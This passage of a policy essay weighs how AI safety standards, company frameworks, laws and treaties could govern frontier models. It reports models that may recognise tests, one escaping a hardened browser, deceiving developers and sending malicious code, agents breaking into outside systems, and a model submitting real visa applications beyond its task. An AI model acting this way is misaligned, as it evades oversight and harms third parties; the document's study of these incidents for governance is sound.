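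Car makers have exploited this weakness deliberately. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during the test. To write this software, Volkswagen's engineers had to know exactly what the test looked like, which they could learn from the standard. An AI model could learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, if its trainers rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that resembled tests.

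OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret. After an earlier incident, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it was allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, but a model that had learned to recognise this kind of test would get the same score. OpenAI also designed the test for its own model.

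Later reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra show how far a safety score can be from users' experience. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the model 37.6 per cent for alignment, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, nevertheless called it "pretty misaligned". He found it good at producing what an AI grader would reward but poor at working out what the user wanted. His judgement is informal, and he and SemiAnalysis may be assessing different things. A standard would have to define which of these counts as "alignment".

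### Whether to standardise now

Anyone who wants to wait can cite all these problems. Once a regulator writes a test into law, companies design their models and compliance departments around it, and older results lose much of their value if the test changes. This can lock in a test even when everyone knows of a better measure. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that an ISO or IEC committee can start a revision before the usual five-year review. But most of the standards must be bought, which makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in them.

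Until testing methods are standardised, nobody can compare results. If an American laboratory reports that a model is safe and a Chinese laboratory reports that it is dangerous, they may disagree about the model or may have used different tools. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed shared testing practices among the subjects that were urgent and ready for standardisation, and methods for explaining a model's decisions among those that needed more research first.

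Standards bodies could avoid much of the danger by specifying the test procedure but not the tasks. A standard could require a tester to state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had, how much each attempt cost, who judged the answers and how often the judges disagreed. It could also require results from at least two setups, as ARC Prize now reports. These rules would still apply after models saturated a particular test. A separate body could replace the tasks each year and keep them hidden.

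ARC Prize already works roughly this way. It publishes its testing policy, releases new puzzles about once a year and has an outside academic panel review its methods. It takes donations from AI companies, but says donors get no access to hidden puzzles and no say over when it publishes. A safety test would need stronger protection, because a company could lose the right to sell a product if its model failed.

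Thresholds are harder to standardise because they express how much risk a government will accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* therefore suggests that countries with similar values set safety thresholds together, while the United States and China cooperate on subjects such as incident response plans. Some developers have also set their own thresholds. If different groups of countries and companies used the same test procedure, they could compare scores even if they disagreed about which scores were acceptable.

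## AI safety norms set outside standards bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for when they could release their most capable models. American officials sometimes intervened directly, and legislators in Europe and California later required developers to have such rules. No standards committee decided when the two companies could release these models. These events support the rival explanation that AI safety norms come from whoever builds the models, controls access to a large market, or supplies something developers need, such as chips. Such norms can stop a release within weeks, but the people who made them can also drop them quickly.

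### How a company sets its own limits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As Anthropic (2026) explains, the policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it activated the third level, which included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. It left the fourth level and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what protection models at those levels would need.

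OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first model to reach this level, GPT-6 Astra. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

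The Critical designation required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents running a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems. It delayed a larger training run until 28 August 2026 while it tightened isolation and monitoring. At the start of September it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

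OpenAI's framework therefore addressed which abilities call for special protection, a question that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. But OpenAI also chose the threshold and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough. The framework may not have caused the whole delay, since the security incident would have put pressure on any company. Just before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

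### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top". OpenAI adopted a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did in May 2024, and Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging them. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain had asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese (Zhipu AI), promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds.

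The European Union then used the same approach for the most capable general-purpose models, for which it has no harmonised standards yet. The AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025, independent experts completed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that already had a framework would have been familiar with the steps in the code's safety chapter. A company that signs the chapter writes a framework, defines levels of risk, decides before release whether the risk is acceptable, and sends a report to the EU's AI Office.

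The code also contains duties that a company cannot remove through its own policy, such as deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company has to stop. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a text from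 SC 42 could influence it, but the company decides how.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company that expected to gain $50 million by ignoring its framework once would still profit after paying the fine, although it might lose customers or face further penalties. The law's main effect is probably to make companies publish their rules and to make breaking them legally risky.

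### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

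The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. It rested on an internal norm and could not have rested on a formal standard, because none has a pass mark for deception.

However, outsiders could not tell how safe a model had to be for OpenAI to release it. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Either the shelved model was worse or OpenAI had tightened its standard since releasing Astra, and the company's brief explanation does not make clear which.

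### Assessors inside the companies

Independent testers had usually examined a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while a company is still developing it or using it internally. It also argues that the company's monitoring matters as much as the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted testers to have the same access as employees.

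Anthropic promised to do this, and in October 2026 it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a matching promise on 12 September. As with the safety frameworks, the practice spread because one leading company did not want to look less careful than another.

OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another non-profit, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings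 of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had suggested. "Employee-level access" had no agreed definition that anyone could use to hold OpenAI to its word.

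### Governments that control markets and chips

A government can affect an AI model's release without waiting for a standard. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

On 29 September the administration reached a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to introduce internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to consider the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility that its steps would later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Auditors need criteria for judging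 whether a control works, so a standards committee's text could still become useful, but the companies and the White House agreed on the audits first.

Control of chips also gives the American government influence over foreign developers. Its restrictions on Huawei showed how much damage it could do by withholding chips, but it can also offer them in return for better security. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have made it easier for foreign data-centre operators to buy large numbers of advanced chips if they met security requirements, some of which came from existing American government standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A country that controls a scarce input can therefore give foreign companies a reason to adopt a standard without winning a vote in a standards body, but a change of government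 can remove that incentive.

### Norms that come with software

Developers also adopt norms when they use one another's software. For example, many researchers used to share AI models in a Python file format called pickle, whose files could run hidden malicious code when opened. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, released a safer format called safetensors in 2022 and later made it the default in its widely used software library. Safetensors files also loaded faster, so most users had no reason to resist the change.

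The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has spread for similar reasons. It gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. A calendar service, for example, sends the application a list of its tools and the information each one needs. The model chooses a tool, the application sends the request, and the service returns the result.

Without a common protocol, connecting 10 applications to 100 services could need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With one, each application and service has to support the protocol only once, which takes 110 implementations. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol, MCP, in March 2025 and Google followed, although both compete with Anthropic. In terms of the format game, each gained more from a shared format than from having its own.

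In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded with support from Google, Microsoft and others. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which also houses C2PA. The transfer reduced the risk that Anthropic would change the protocol to suit itself, and gave rivals a reason to keep investing in it. But the engineers who maintained MCP continued to make the technical decisions, and countries have no votes.

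MCP's safety features are weaker than its technical ones. The first version had no standard way to check whether an application was allowed to use a service. A revision in March 2025 added one but left it optional. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a model's use of a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. An application must format its requests correctly to work, but it can leave out permission prompts and still work, and may be more convenient without them.

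### Do Chinese models carry Chinese rules abroad?

Wong and Fedasiuk warn that the spread of cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards, but they do not measure this effect. The models themselves have spread. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models over the previous year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one automated system may download the same model many times and a company may never use a model it has downloaded.

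Chinese political rules also appear to affect how the models behave abroad. China's content tests give developers a reason to train acceptable answers into the model, and anyone who downloads the model gets that training too. Consistent with this, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives more often than American models did.

The effect may extend beyond political questions. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 produced code with severe security flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. When the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended result of the model's political training. If so, that training could affect even programmers with no interest in Chinese politics.

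However, users can retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. A small company or ministry is less likely to do this and may not realize it needs to.

Using a Chinese model does not make a country adopt Chinese law, and it creates little technical lock-in. DeepSeek's online service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, an American de facto standard, so a customer can often switch suppliers with small changes to its software. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese models can spread political answers and weak safeguards. Researchers could test Wong and Fedasiuk's broader claim by checking whether governments that rely on Chinese models later copy Chinese rules on content or registration more often than similar governments that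 don't rely on them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The developers of the most capable models are based in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two countries could cover most of these companies without a standards body. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

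The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. A spoken promise between presidents may still restrain their armed forces, and no ISO committee could have obtained it. But officials applying it will have to decide what counts as taking part, because one government might accept a person having three seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer and the other might not.

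The incident channel between the two governments can be useful in an emergency even without precise rules, because one can ask the other what has happened. For routine warnings, they would need to agree on which events to report and what information to include. A standards body could help with that, but only the governments can decide how much to reveal about their own companies.

### When a company changes its policy

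The strongest evidence for the value of formal rules is Anthropic's change to its own policy. The original version required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable faster than it could make them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible system. Semafor reported that one executive told *Time* it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

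Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Some of the strongest security measures would have needed government help, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

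The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular risk reports, which outsiders review in some circumstances. Its goals for future safety work are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now doubted such promises from any laboratory.

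OpenAI, like Anthropic, has reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed this if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies are in the same position as the players in the safety game.

The table compares how easily different norms can change and what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Norm | Who can change it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
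|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Loss of trust |
| A large developer's framework under SB 53 | The company, but it must publish and justify important changes | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The companies and the administration | Political pressure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42's members, through ballots | Loss of a certificate, and of contracts that require one |

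A standard on pausing development would have stayed in force after Anthropic changed its mind. The company could still have stopped following it, but customers would have had a fixed text to judge the change against, and other developers could have kept using it. By April 2026 Anthropic had published six versions of its policy in about two and a half years. Frequent revisions can improve a policy as the technology changes, but they also make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its earlier promises.

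SB 53 gives some protection even without a standard, because it requires large developers to explain any important change to their frameworks within 30 days. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through documents separate from its voluntary policy, including a "Frontier Compliance Framework", so it can revise that policy without necessarily changing anything California can enforce.

### Who should decide, and for whom

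Another argument for formal bodies is that private companies should not make such decisions for everyone else. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of OpenAI's decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. The company loses money when it delays a model, and its competitors have an incentive to use the delay to get ahead.

However, Jackson wanted governments, not standards committees, to assess models and decide whether they could be released. Companies employ many of the experts who write standards, so moving a decision to ISO would not remove commercial interests from it. But ISO's members can object and appeal under published rules, while OpenAI's users had no such rights when the company decided what standard GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet.

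Formal bodies also include more countries. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and the talks in Shenzhen involved two governments. In SC 42, any of the 49 participating countries can propose a text. A hospital in Kenya has little chance of negotiating safety terms with OpenAI, but it can ask a local supplier for a certificate to an international standard. The certificate would help with the products the hospital buys, but it would give the hospital no say over whether OpenAI should train a more dangerous model.

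## Which AI safety properties a standard can hold in place internationally

A committee can write a standard about almost any safety property, from the layout of an incident report to a ban on training a dangerous model. Whether companies in rival countries would keep to it depends on the answers to five questions:

- Can outsiders observe whether a developer complies?
- Does the measure keep its meaning as models change?
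- Does a developer gain by complying when others do?
- Can someone check compliance without exposing secrets?
- Can a market or an authority refuse those who fail?

### Applying the five tests

The most important question is whether developers gain by complying. If they do, as with a common format, the other questions hardly matter. If they don't, compliance depends on detection and penalties, as in the safety game. Observation and confidential checks help inspectors catch defectors, a stable measure helps them avoid mistakes, and refusal is the penalty. A property that developers don't gain from therefore needs all four, and may not hold if even one is missing.

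| Property | Outsiders can observe it | Stable measure | Developer gains | Checks can stay confidential | Someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and incident-report formats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Identity of models and agents | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content provenance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Risk-management process | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
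| Protection of model weights | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on model behaviour | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Agreement not to train or deploy | Partly | Partly | No | Not yet | Partly |

All these answers are judgements, but some have more evidence than others. Audits of social media platforms support the row on provenance, and the rapid saturation of benchmarks supports the "no" on whether capability thresholds stay stable. No international agreement limits AI training, so the last row rests on reasoning and on comparisons with other technologies. Readers could also dispute the order of the middle rows. For example, someone who expects governments to let cleared inspectors into one another's data centres would rank the protection of weights higher.

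*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reached a broadly similar order by asking which countries should work together. It rated a committee open to all countries high in legitimacy but low in speed and expertise, and considered it best suited to standards for interfaces and networks.

### Incident reports

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a common reporting form for the OECD. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which 10 appeared in at least three of the systems and 19 filled gaps.

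Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the name of the AI system are all optional, so two governments could each receive a valid report of the same event and be unable to tell. Countries can make more fields compulsory, and each decides for itself how to respond to a report.

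A company that operates in many countries would rather fill in one form than twenty, so a common format should spread without much enforcement. The European Commission has already said its draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to align with the OECD's framework.

Agreeing on which events a company must report is harder. In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. An event counts even if it affects no outsider. The advice defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

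*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows how much the definition of an incident matters. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, but under the OECD's definitions, which require harm for an "incident", it would probably be a "hazard" at most.

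Compulsory reporting covers much less. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American state laws. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. No known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the law required a report even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did report that case to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether EU law required a report.

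Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, explain why such laws miss serious events. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually not the harm, because the thief uses the model somewhere else. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

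Gomez and colleagues also found that laws treat each incident separately. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Any one of them might fall below a reporting threshold, but together they did severe harm. EU rules address this problem for banks by requiring them to combine computer failures that have the same cause. The researchers' eight-step procedure also combines incidents, but it still discarded one of their ten test cases, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which a government would probably want to hear about.

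Companies also have reasons to report late or say little. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

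Designers of incident reporting systems also have to choose who must report, one of seven choices that Wei and Heim (2025) set out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Laws aimed at the largest developers will miss people who run open models themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Such a worm would leave no trace in a developer's logs, so Matias and Zhang argue for reporting that does not depend on developers.

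### Identifying models and agents

A hash can identify a downloaded model. But even harmless retraining changes the hash, and someone who uses a model over the internet never sees the file, so they have to trust the company's label.

Agents are easier to identify, at least when their operators cooperate. Since 2025, an IETF group has been developing a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. The agent signs each request with its operator's private key, and the website checks the signature, much as an app checks a C2PA manifest. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

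This property does well on the tests because blocking unsigned agents is an immediate penalty that takes little effort to impose. A shop that blocks unknown bots can admit a signed shopping agent, so the agent's operator gains by signing, and the shop doesn't need a regulator to enforce it. Signatures would also help after an accident. If Anthropic's test agent had signed its requests, the State Department could have traced the visa applications without waiting for Anthropic to find them. For this reason, GovAI wants governments to require more reliable attribution of agents.

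However, an agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass for a person, and a malicious operator would not sign. Websites could require every visitor to prove they are human, but honest users would lose some privacy. The benefit depends on whether operators switch signing on, as with the optional protections in 5G, and a signature doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

Provenance and risk management come next because developers gain less from them. Platforms that have to display provenance labels gain even less, so provenance depends partly on the law. Customers who ask for a certificate can keep a risk-management procedure in place, but they cannot ensure any particular level of safety.

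### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security against such theft in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection against a nation state attacking a priority target.

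In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in August Anthropic itself had described state attackers with previously unknown exploits as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no leading developer could stop them. The dispute illustrates why weight security is hard to observe. Outsiders have to estimate it, and the people who know how secure the weights are have a commercial interest in what is reported.

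A developer has reason to protect its model weights because a rival could use stolen ones to compete with it. But if a hostile state stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on other people. Companies would therefore probably pay for good commercial security but stop well short of level 5, which is consistent with the reported ratings.

A written standard already exists for level 5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls, built on NIST's general catalogue of security measures. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies would have to start on these now to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests he does not expect companies to manage it alone.

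Inspection would be a further problem for an international standard, because a developer that shows inspectors its defences also shows them where to attack. The United States could send inspectors with security clearances to American companies, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China admitting each other's inspectors.

Hardware might eventually reduce the need for visits. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a specification from the company OPAQUE that ties a model to particular machines. If it worked, a developer could prove, without revealing much else, that its weights ran only on approved chips. So far, OPAQUE's public demonstration has used synthetic evidence, not evidence from real chips.

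Even if model weights were perfectly protected, other information could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can pass on a valuable training method, and it lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. A standard for protecting weights would also have no effect on companies that publish theirs.

### Capability thresholds and limits on behaviour

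*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but AI has no such quantity. A committee could agree on the safeguards for "level 3" and still have no lasting way to tell which models belong there.

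Test results are also hard to turn into a threshold, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti for tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. Such trials would be more convincing than quick tests, but Anthropic's were too slow to keep up with new models.

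Limits on behaviour are somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can test a public model without seeing its weights. In July 2026 FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and found large differences (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use, so the others could not claim that the defences were impractical.

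An international standard could probably keep a few narrow limits in place, such as a refusal to help with chemical weapons. Broader limits would fail, either because a model may recognise when it is being tested, which makes compliance hard to measure, or because governments disagree about which answers are acceptable.

### Agreements not to train

Most proposed treaties would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors could count the chips involved, since developers need large numbers of them and they come from a concentrated supply chain. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the highest threshold, from the campaign group PauseAI, is 10,000 times the lowest, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The thresholds proposed by Tolga Bilge and by Robert Trager and colleagues fall in between.

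The difference determines what inspectors would have to find. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that. For a run of 100 days,

number of chips = threshold ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds).

| Threshold (calculations) | Where it appears | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Fewer than 1 |
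| 10²³ | Bilge | About 30 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | About 290 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | About 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | About 29,000 |

A foreign government could probably find a site with 29,000 such chips, because it would draw roughly 40 megawatts. But a single chip would reach Miotti and Wasil's threshold in about a month. Nobody could find every office with one, so the strictest limits are the hardest to enforce.

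Technical progress makes this worse. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs eight times the limit today would fit under it in three years. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth, and inspectors would have to look for sites with about 3,600 chips instead of 29,000. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, which no treaty conference or ISO ballot could manage.

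Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is used for, because developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for each fingerprint with a training record that the inspectors could partly re-run.

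Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of a country's chips, a random sample of *m* chips would include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would need to sample 29 chips if *f* is 10 per cent and about 300 if *f* is 1 per cent. This assumes that they know where all the chips are and that a government holding a chip cannot falsify its records. Inspectors would also have to re-run the training records somewhere that kept the developer's methods secret.

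A ban on deployment would be easier to observe if it covered only public releases, but a company could still use a forbidden model internally, for example to help build the next one, and outsiders might not know. Even a developer that wanted a slower pace would gain by continuing while its rivals stopped. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by companies, government monitoring and international collaboration. It acknowledges that governments would have to change the incentives, but leaves concrete proposals for later.

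### What aviation and nuclear safeguards have besides standards

Trager and colleagues suggest an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which sets aviation standards, including those for pilots' licences and aircraft. A country may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO, but other members need not recognise its licences and certificates unless its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well each country supervises its airlines.

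ICAO's members can keep out a foreign airline, though ICAO itself cannot ground one. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines may not add flights to the United States. India failed in January 2014 and regained its rating in April 2015, after agreeing to hire more inspectors. The European Union banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore needs its own government to have competent inspectors.

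Aviation also has a good way of learning from failure. Crashes are hard to hide, and ICAO's rules also require countries to investigate serious near-misses, with the aim of preventing accidents rather than assigning blame. AI companies have no equivalent protection for candid reports.

Nuclear safeguards rely more on inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure, seal and film it. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a measure that does not become obsolete every few months. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council. Since 1992 the main suppliers have generally refused nuclear exports to countries that do not accept full safeguards, though they exempted India in 2008.

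| | Civil aviation | Nuclear safeguards | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Chicago Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None that limits training |
| What inspectors can measure | Licences, aircraft, accidents | Kilograms of material | Chips; abilities only roughly |
| Who inspects | ICAO and national regulators | IAEA | Companies, invited assessors, some governments |
| Who can refuse | Countries that control airports and airspace | Suppliers of fuel and equipment | Individual markets; chip suppliers |
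| What members gain | Routes abroad | Civil nuclear technology | No agreed benefit |

Safeguards have failed too. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992, inspectors caught North Korea when their samples did not match its plutonium declaration. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so detection was not enough without a penalty strong enough to deter it.

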